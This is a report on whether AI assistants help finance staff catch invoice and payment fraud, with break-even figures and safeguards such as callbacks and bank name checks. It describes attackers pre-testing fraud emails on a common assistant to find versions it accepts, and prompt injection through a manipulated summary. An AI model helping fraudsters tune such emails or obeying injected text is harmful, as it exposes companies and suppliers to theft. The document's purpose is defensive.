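An approver with an AI assistant will usually catch more fraud than the approver would alone, but often less than the assistant would alone. Figures from the phishing experiments suggest that the pair catches more than either alone only if the assistant catches roughly 72% to 80% of frauds. That range is uncertain, and attackers can push the assistant's catch rate below it by choosing requests that it handles badly.

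### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

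The loss appeared in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as text or images, the pair did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Approving a payment is a choice between options and writing to a supplier is a creative task, so an assistant might help Dana write a better email without helping Dana decide whether to pay.

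The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews, the closer comparison for fraudulent invoices, with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which is still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

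Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, most of them not in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. The results also varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to what would happen in any one finance department.

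A person working with an assistant can do much worse than the assistant alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that physicians scored 74% on a test of diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

But some pairs do better than either member alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz matches in which teams of experienced players answered a question, saw answers from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. The teams got 43% right before seeing the AI answers and 82% afterwards. A randomly chosen AI teammate got 59%, and someone who always knew which of the two AI systems to believe would have got 78%.

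The question writers made this easier by choosing questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses. The players also got regular feedback and became much better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed. An approver, by contrast, may not learn for weeks, or ever, that a payment went to a criminal.

### Where an assistant breaks even

An assistant helps with the frauds it catches and does harm with the ones it misses. The net change in the share of frauds that people catch is

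change = a(h1 − p1) − (1 − a)(p0 − h0)

where a is the assistant's hit rate. On frauds the assistant catches, people have a hit rate of p1 without it and h1 with it. On frauds it misses, their hit rates are p0 without it and h0 with it.

The two SmishX studies provide figures for people. When the assistant was right, their hit rate on phishing rose from 0.83 to 0.97, a gain of 14 percentage points. When it was wrong, their hit rate fell from 0.48 to 0.12, a loss of 36 points. The assistant breaks even when

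0.14a = 0.36(1 − a), so a = 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72

An assistant that catches less than 72% of frauds would leave this company worse off than no assistant. In Litvak's phishing test, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% under its best prompt. That rate would raise the share of frauds the approvers catch by about 11 percentage points. Under a similar prompt, the 11 models in the test caught an average of 46.5% of phishing emails with matching domains, which would lower that share by about 13 points. GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1% of those emails, which would lower it by about 21 points.

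The participants' overall accuracy was 71%, but that figure includes their many mistakes about genuine messages. Using 0.71 for p1 would therefore understate how well they caught fraud and overstate the assistant's usefulness. It would lower the break-even point to 58%, with a gain of 22 points at 93.7% and a loss of 7 points at 47%.

The same figures also give each arrangement's hit rate.

| Who decides | If the assistant catches 93.7% | If the assistant catches 46.5% |
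|---|---|---|
| Approver alone | 81% | 64% |
| Assistant alone | 94% | 47% |
| Approver who sees the assistant's verdict | 92% | 52% |

In both columns, the pair's performance falls between the approver's and the assistant's, much as in the meta-analyses. With the better assistant, people ignore a few correct warnings and catch almost none of the frauds it misses. With the worse one, they abandon many of their own correct answers.

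An approver with an assistant catches more fraud than either alone only if the assistant's hit rate is between 72%, the break-even point with the approver alone, and about 80%. Above that range, the assistant does better alone because approvers reject more correct warnings than the number of frauds they catch that it missed. Even within the range, the benefit is tiny. At a hit rate of 76%, the pair would catch about 77% of frauds, compared with 76% for the assistant alone and 75% for the approver alone.

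These numbers are too weak to base a purchase on, because they combine people's reactions to text messages with models' scores on emails, and h0 was estimated from a single message. Even if that message is typical, the break-even point could be anywhere from 65% to 75%, because it is uncertain how many people switch.

Pearson's face experiment offers a rough check, because it measured the effects of right and wrong guidance on the same people. The guidance would have had to be right between 54% and 75% of the time for people to do as well with it as without it, depending on which estimate of their unaided accuracy is correct. The exact threshold is uncertain, but both sets of data suggest that an assistant has to be right more than half the time before it helps.

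The calculation also leaves out false alarms. An assistant that slightly lowers the share of frauds caught could still be worth having if it prevents hundreds of honest suppliers from being wrongly suspected. SmishX similarly reduced false alarms about genuine messages.

### When the approver and the assistant make the same mistakes

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose an assistant catches 937 of 1,000 frauds and approvers act on every warning. If approvers caught 83% of the other 63, 11 would get through. That number would rise to 33 if those 63 were as hard to judge as the message that SmishX misclassified and approvers caught 48% of them. It would rise to 55 if the assistant's verdict also misled approvers, so that they caught 12%.

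Some evidence suggests that the same features deceive people and AI models. In *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), models missed phishing emails that used the recipient's name, job and company and had a clear, relevant purpose. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) found that most models missed phishing mainly because it had no clear warning signs, and that signs of trustworthiness misled them further. *SoK* (2025), a review of AI-written phishing, cites research in which people were worse at detecting phishing messages that invoked authority. The AI models in the Enron simulation were likewise worse at detecting phishing in emails from managers. These studies don't measure how often one payment request would fool both an approver and an assistant, and there doesn't seem to be a published figure.

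Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, studied this problem mathematically. In their model, the most an assistant can add is

value added = value of both sets of information together − value of the person's information alone

An assistant that has read only what the approver has read may add very little, however accurate it is. People can also lose some of the benefit through "correlation neglect", treating the assistant's advice as separate evidence when it comes from the same source as their own opinion. For example, Dana might feel surer of the packaging email because the assistant had read it and found it plausible too.

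In the model, whether an assistant helps depends on how much its information overlaps with the approver's. With little overlap, even a fairly weak assistant helps. With moderate overlap, an assistant does harm unless it is accurate enough to make up for the double counting. With high overlap, the company does best to use either the approver or the assistant alone, whichever is better. This result is theoretical and assumes that people don't get better at using the advice, but it supports giving the assistant access to past payments that Dana hasn't read instead of asking it for a second opinion on the email.

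The quiz matches show that agreement can have a strong effect. When a team had a wrong answer and one of its AI teammates agreed, the team failed to adopt a correct answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time.

### Attackers choose what the assistant sees

A fraudster, unlike the quiz writers, wants requests that neither the approver nor the assistant will catch. An assistant's hit rate in a test therefore measures only how well it did on that test's emails, and attackers can send it different ones.

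Many companies use the same few assistants, so a criminal can also subscribe to one, test different versions of an invoice email on it, and send only the versions it accepts. The target company never sees the failed drafts. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organisations that use the same AI systems can have the same weaknesses, so an email that gets past an assistant at one company may work at many others.

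Litvak ran a small test that resembles this kind of selection, using ten real phishing emails with matching domains that three models had all missed, even under a prompt that warned them about such attacks. When the models judged the same emails again, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each let through nine, and Grok 4.1 Fast let through seven. This is not surprising, because the models ran on a setting meant to make their answers repeatable, but it suggests that an email that has worked once can be worth sending again. Among all the matching-domain emails, models caught 51% of those that shared a file, but only 29% of those about client proposals and 36% of those about supplier contracts, both of which finance staff see all the time.

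The SmishX figures show how much an attacker gains from getting past the assistant. Without an assistant, people were already about three times as likely to be fooled by the message SmishX missed as by the ones it caught, and seeing the assistant's verdicts raised this to about 30 times.

Attackers can't perfectly predict from practice runs how a company's assistant will respond, because they may not know the company's instructions to it or which records it can search. Many criminals will also keep sending mass emails that assistants catch easily. The danger is greatest for companies that use a common assistant with its standard settings and make payments large enough to justify the effort of practising.

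### One large loss can outweigh many small catches

The break-even point counts every fraud equally, but a company cares about how much money it loses. Suppose it receives 100 fraudulent requests in a year. The assistant catches 94 crude ones asking for $5,000 each and misses six careful ones asking for $48,000 each, like the packaging invoice.

At the SmishX rates, approvers with the assistant would stop about 13 more of the small frauds than approvers without it, saving about $66,000. They would also miss about two more of the large ones, which would cost about $104,000. Overall, the company would catch about 11 more frauds but lose about $38,000 more.

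If the assistant catches 93.7% of frauds, this happens once the average missed fraud is about six times as large as the average caught one. Such a gap is plausible because criminals have more reason to study a supplier's correspondence when the payment is large. A manager who counts only the frauds caught would think the assistant was a success.

In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile, even when AI is more accurate on average, if that person prevents rare but very costly errors. An approver can do that only by still checking the requests that the assistant gets wrong.

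### When should the assistant block a request without asking?

If the assistant blocked every fraud it detected, approvers could no longer approve a request despite a correct warning. If they also judged the remaining requests as carefully as they would without an assistant, the company would catch about 97% of frauds with the better assistant in the table and 72% with the worse one. In both cases, that is more than either the approver or the assistant would catch alone.

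The assistant can remove the obvious frauds and leave the approver to check the rest, so that they don't both decide the same case. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. The hard part is getting approvers to keep checking properly once they know that the assistant has already removed the obvious frauds.

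Automatic blocking also has a cost, because it stops some genuine requests. In the earlier example with 100,000 requests, only about one flag in 41 was a real fraud. Suppose the average fraud is worth $48,000 and approvers already stop 97% of the frauds that the assistant flags. Blocking would save the remaining 3%, or $1,440 per flagged fraud, but it would also stop about 40 genuine requests for each one. It would therefore be worthwhile only if each wrongly blocked request cost the company less than about $36. Leaving a supplier unpaid would probably cost more.

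If tired approvers acted on only half of the flagged frauds, automatic blocking would be worthwhile as long as each mistaken block cost less than about $600. Automatic blocking is therefore easiest to justify where staff have stopped reading the warnings, or where a particular kind of warning is nearly always right. A warning about a link to a known phishing page might qualify, but one about a new bank account would not, because honest suppliers change banks too.

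A company could find out which warnings are reliable enough by having experienced staff review a sample of each kind. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops a method that uses experts' evaluations of an AI's answers to automate as much work as possible while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. For fraud, the error rate would reliably stay below that limit only while new requests resembled the ones staff had reviewed.

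Few of the 110 combinations of model and prompt in Litvak's test were accurate enough to block emails unsupervised. Only four did well on a score that heavily penalised blocking more than 10% of genuine emails, and all four did much worse on phishing with matching domains. Automatic blocking would also not stop the packaging email unless the assistant flagged it.

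## Which safeguards still work when the assistant is wrong?

The most reliable safeguards work even if the assistant and the approver both accept a fraudulent request as genuine. The most useful is calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had. On-screen warnings and rules that make people decide before they see the assistant's verdict are weaker, because someone still has to notice the fraud. Training staff to recognise suspicious messages seems weaker still. No study seems to have compared these measures in a finance team that uses an AI assistant, so this ranking is based partly on experiments with email links and partly on how the frauds work.

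### A payment stopped after approval

In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over an alleged fraud of about $129 million. Police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the men between June and September, and extradition requests are pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors have not yet proved the allegations in court.

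According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group often targeted accounting departments. An employee would receive an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. The group then used AI on a phone or video call to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive referred the employee to an impostor posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who explained where to wire the money.

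The fake lawyer made the request look as if someone else had confirmed it. Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, quotes from the indictment and notes that the group generally used the names of real lawyers, so an employee who searched for the name would probably have found a real person at a real firm. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for these calls. If an employee asked whether any colleagues had signed the confidentiality agreement, the caller was to answer that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. After that answer, talking to a colleague would have felt like going behind the chief executive's back.

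In October 2024, the group allegedly tried this on a New York investment firm. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that an employee had already authorised a transfer of $2.85 million when the firm's operations department stopped it. A month later, a Rhode Island bank lost about $2.68 million, and *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) lists a loss of $11.5 million at a British technology company.

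The New York employee was deceived as thoroughly as the others, but someone who had not been on the calls could still hold the wire transfer. Brinsa found no explanation in the indictment of why the back office stepped in. It may have followed a routine check, noticed something odd about the receiving account, or been lucky.

In this case, the criminals allegedly used AI, and there is no sign that an assistant gave the firm bad advice. But an approver misled by an assistant would also sincerely believe that a fraudulent request was genuine. A control that can stop the payment after approval doesn't depend on what convinced the approver.

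### Calling a number already on file

The FBI has long advised companies to confirm changes of account details through a second channel. For the packaging invoice, Dana would call the supplier on a number from an old contract or from the supplier record as it stood before the request arrived. If the supplier hasn't changed banks, the call stops the fraud, even if the fraudster copied Tom's style perfectly and the assistant judged the email genuine.

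Calling the supplier's real number also works against cloned voices, because Dana can rely on the number without having to recognise the person who answers. An incoming call from "Tom" proves nothing, and neither does a call to a lawyer whose number came from the person asking for money.

The check fails if the phone number comes from the fraudster, for example in the email's signature or, as in the Gemini demonstration, in a summary that an attacker has manipulated. A patient fraudster could also ask the company to update the supplier's phone number one month and its bank account the next. Changes to contact details therefore need the same verification as changes to bank details, and Dana shouldn't ask the assistant for the number unless the assistant can read only the older, protected record.

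What Dana asks also matters, because a busy receptionist may say yes to "Can you confirm the new account we received?" without checking. It is safer to ask for the person who handles the supplier's banking, ask whether the account has changed, and have that person read out the number.

Calls take time, but a company can limit them to requests where a mistake would be expensive. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 requests to change bank details were fraudulent. At ten minutes each, calling about all 1,000 would take about 167 hours. If each fraud was worth $48,000 and the assistant and approver together stopped 92% of them, the calls would save about $38 per call, or $230 per hour of work. If only one request in 1,000 was fraudulent, they would save about $23 per hour, which might not cover the clerk's wages. The 92% figure assumes that the assistant does well. If attackers chose requests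 that it handled badly and the two stopped only 52%, the calls would save well over $100 per hour, even at the lower fraud rate.

This protects the company only if staff call regardless of the assistant's assessment. The table extends the earlier calculation for the SmishX participants and assumes that a properly made call always exposes the fraud.

| Frauds that get through | If the assistant catches 93.7% | If the assistant catches 46.5% |
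|---|---|---|
| No calls | 8% | 48% |
| Staff skip 5% of calls | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Staff skip half the calls when the assistant raises no concern, and 5% of the others | 3% | 24% |

Ten times as many frauds get through with the weaker assistant if staff treat its approval as a reason not to call. A company can prevent this by using ordinary code in its payment software to require the call whenever the account number changes.

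### What the bank can check

Banks in some countries compare the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. In Britain, this check is called Confirmation of Payee. Since October 2025, European Union rules have required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check before a transfer.

In the packaging case, the company would enter the supplier's name with the fraudster's account number, and the bank would probably report that they don't match. The bank takes the name from its own customer records, which neither the email nor the assistant can change, so the check can still catch the fraud when everyone at the company has missed it.

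A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a fraudster can register a company with a name close to the supplier's and open an account for it. The fraudster can also explain a mismatch in advance, for example by writing that a finance company now collects the supplier's invoices. Dana may then take the bank's warning as confirmation of the story. European rules also allow business customers to opt out of the check for batches of payments. A finance department that pays suppliers in batches and opts out to save time would lose the check on the payments that need it.

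In the United States, a company can't assume that the receiving bank will check whether the name and account number match. The commercial code governing wire transfers generally lets the bank rely on the number alone unless it knows that the two belong to different people. In *How Banks Can Better Prepare For Wire Fraud Risks*, Clarkston advises banks to limit their liability by dealing with such discrepancies, but a company would need to ask its own bank what it checks and when.

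It is hard to tell how much name matching reduces fraud. A fall in invoice fraud after a scheme begins could be partly due to other measures banks introduced at the same time. Criminals can also move to countries or kinds of payment that the scheme doesn't cover.

### Second approvers and waiting periods

A second approval adds little if both people rely on the same information, as they seem to have done in Baltimore. The second approver should at least see the original email, the invoice and the old supplier record, not just the assistant's summary and notes.

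Original documents are still not enough to catch the packaging fraud, because the email comes from the real mailbox and the invoice matches the order. It would be better to give the second person a different job, such as calling the supplier while the first approver checks the purchase. For the executive fraud, Brinsa similarly recommends that someone who wasn't on the call confirm the receiving account with information the callers didn't supply. Brinsa adds that the company should stand by an employee who holds a payment even if the caller really is the boss. Without that support, a junior clerk with the authority to stop a wire may not dare to use it.

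AI agents need the same separation of duties as human staff, but splitting the work between two agents wouldn't help if both relied on the fraudster's email.

Waiting before the first payment to a new account can also help, but only if someone uses the time to check the account. Baltimore's first payment went out two days after the fraudster's account took effect. A two-week wait would have delayed it, but nobody at the city was checking, so the money might have left anyway, only later. If staff do check, the delay gives them time to reach a supplier's bookkeeper who is away, and makes a Friday deadline less effective at rushing them. The real supplier might also ask why its invoice is unpaid, which could expose the fraud.

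A notice sent during the wait must not go only to the address that made the request. In the packaging case, the fraudster controls that mailbox and would confirm the change. A small test payment has the same weakness, since the fraudster can report that it arrived.

The company could instead keep paying into the old account until it has verified the new one. The real supplier then gets its money even if the request is fraudulent. If the request is genuine and the old account is closed, the payment will usually bounce, which is inconvenient, but the company can send it again. Fraudsters seem to anticipate this. The claim in Tom's email that an audit stops the old bank from receiving funds gives Dana a reason not to use the old account.

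### Warnings that make people stop

Controls inside the approval screen take less time than phone calls, but they depend more on the approver. The best evidence comes from research on warnings about suspicious links. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (Petelka, Zou and Schaub, 2019) compared banners at the top of an email with warnings close to the link. Some of the warnings near the link appeared when the user hovered over it. A "forced attention" version disabled the original link, so users could continue only by clicking the address shown inside the warning.

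*Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, an online experiment with 701 people, found that warnings near the link reduced clicks on phishing links more than banners did, and that forced attention was the most effective. *Anti-Phishing Warnings in Email Inboxes*, a summary of the wider project, adds that warnings near the link also work better than full-screen browser warnings that appear after the click. In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues (2025) then studied forced attention alongside a delay that briefly disables the link. The project summary reports that such restrictions, including a delay, can make warnings more effective.

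*URL Inspection Tasks* tested a more demanding approach with 2,673 people from three cultures with different languages and alphabets. Before visiting a website, participants had to choose the correct address from a list, or highlight or retype the domain name. These tasks significantly reduced the rate of successful phishing.

For a payment, a banner would be a yellow strip at the top of the screen with the text "this request may be unusual". Forced attention would be an "approve" button that stays inactive until the approver has dealt with the changed account number. But the task has to direct attention to evidence the fraudster doesn't control. Retyping the new account number from the packaging invoice would reveal nothing, since the fraudster wrote the invoice. A better form would require the number Dana called, where it came from and who answered.

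These experiments measured clicks on links, and a form can fail in other ways. For example, Dana could enter "called Tom, confirmed" without calling him. The company could check a sample of entries against phone records to catch false ones and see whether people had stopped taking the form seriously.

The warning must also appear on the right requests. A link warning helps only when software has identified the link as suspicious, and forcing staff to pay attention to the assistant's flags would not help them catch a fraud it misses. If a changed account number triggers the warning, the warning will appear even when the assistant misses the fraud.

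Too many interruptions would cause the same approval fatigue as an AI agent's constant permission prompts. If a finance team required the same form for every routine purchase, staff would soon fill it in without thinking. But the team probably handles far fewer changes of bank details than invoices, so it can interrupt staff for every change without causing this fatigue.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

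Another way to limit the assistant's influence is to have approvers decide before they see its advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two related designs with 199 people who received advice from a simulated AI about ingredients in meals. One design made participants decide first and then let them change their answer, another showed the advice only on request, and the third made them wait for it.

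Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation straight away. But the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Staff in a finance department might therefore complain most about the most protective screen, and a manager could easily remove the extra step after a few months with no fraud.

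Showing advice only on request may also backfire. In the lie-detection experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people followed a "lie" verdict far more often when they had asked for it. An approver who must request advice may think more before asking but less after getting an answer.

The SmishX studies, which used a modern language model, show that deciding first doesn't reliably protect people from a wrong verdict. Participants answered alone before reading each explanation, yet most of those who had recognised the misclassified phishing message still changed their minds. Wang and colleagues did not include a group that saw the verdict immediately, so we can't tell whether deciding first prevented some mistakes.

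The approver's first answer would be more useful if the assistant couldn't override it. The payment software could require a call whenever that answer is "suspicious", even if the approver later accepts a reassuring verdict from the assistant. Under that rule, all 24 people who recognised the SmishX message as suspicious would have made the call, instead of perhaps six.

The rule would also lead staff to call about genuine requests. SmishX participants initially suspected 41% of genuine messages. At that rate, the 990 honest requests in the earlier example would lead to about 406 calls, or 68 hours of work. At the NEST-Phish rate of 11.2%, they would lead to about 111 calls. The rule adds nothing for changes of bank details if the company already calls about all of them. It would be most useful for other odd requests, such as an unexpected invoice that the chief executive has supposedly approved.

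### Saying "not confirmed" instead of "safe"

Wang and colleagues suggest cautious wording for when an assistant finds nothing wrong, which leaves open whether the request is fraudulent. A company could turn their suggestion into a stricter rule that the assistant may report finding no evidence of fraud but may never call a request safe.

The case for safeguards that don't depend on the assistant is stronger when the assistant is accurate. SmishX was right about 98.8% of 1,200 real text messages, so users who saw it label a message legitimate would nearly always be right to believe it. That record would also make a rare mistake convincing. Wang and colleagues wrote a phishing message by hand that SmishX accepted, which suggests that an attacker could too.

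They also propose confidence scores, so that software could block messages it rates as very likely to be phishing and leave doubtful ones to the user. This could help with obvious frauds. But a high score on the packaging email might mean only that the order number, address and writing style match, which the fraudster has arranged. "97% likely to be genuine" would probably reassure Dana more than "legitimate", because the number looks like a measurement of the risk.

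Careful wording also has to be short. Fourteen participants in the first SmishX study complained that even its brief explanations were too long, so staff are unlikely to read a paragraph of caveats on every invoice. Six suggested using colours to show the result at a glance. Red for a warning seems sensible, but a green tick beside "no evidence found" would suggest that the invoice is safe, which the wording is meant to avoid.

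For an approval workflow, a better label might be "New account: not confirmed". The software would keep the label, and hold the payment, until a person had recorded a call. The company would then rely less on Dana reading the sentence and more on what the payment system allows. Nobody seems to have tested whether this wording reduces overreliance.

### Training

Training depends most on the approver, who has to remember it at the right moment and apply it to a request that may contain no visible sign of fraud. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees at a US financial technology firm and found that training did not significantly reduce clicks on simulated phishing emails or increase reports of them.

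The difficulty of the email mattered more. Employees clicked on 7% of the easy phishing emails and 15% of the hard ones. The packaging email would surely count as hard, since it comes from a known contact and concerns a real order.

This result is more relevant to approvers than most phishing experiments because the participants were at work in a financial company. But they were deciding whether to click, and the training was about phishing in general, so the result doesn't show that companies shouldn't teach staff how to verify a change of bank details. Calling the number in the old contract is much easier than sensing that an email is fake.

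A company can test that procedure by sending its accounts payable team a realistic request to change a supplier's account, with the supplier's agreement, and recording how many people call before updating it. The test could include a reassuring but wrong summary from the assistant. The company would then learn how often staff skip the call when the assistant misses a fraud, which a click rate doesn't measure.

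### Applying this to the packaging request

When the $48,000 invoice arrives, the assistant can compare it with the purchase order and the supplier record, point out the changed account, and quote the lines about the audit and the phone. It can also open the original email beside the old record and prepare a form for the call. If the assistant gets any of this wrong, the payment software should still detect the new account number and hold the payment.

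The assistant must not decide whether the new account belongs to the supplier. It shouldn't update the record, mark the details as confirmed, take the callback number from recent emails or tell Tom that payment is on its way. A favourable assessment from the assistant shouldn't shorten the hold or remove the need to call. These limits should apply whether or not Microsoft's prompt injection filter works, though it may keep some manipulated emails away from the assistant.

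Dana calls the supplier's main office on the number in last year's contract and asks for someone in accounts. If that person says the supplier still uses its old bank, Dana pays the old account and warns the supplier that someone has broken into Tom's mailbox. If the supplier has changed banks, Dana writes down the account number the person reads out, and a colleague compares it with the one in the request before changing the record. The bank's name check, if there is one, comes after that.

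The fake ServiceNow invoice needs a different check because the company may have no ServiceNow account and no number on file. Dana should look for a purchase order and use the company directory to call the executive who supposedly approved the invoice. If the company decides to buy the subscription, it should get ServiceNow's contact details from a source other than the email or the assistant's summary of it.
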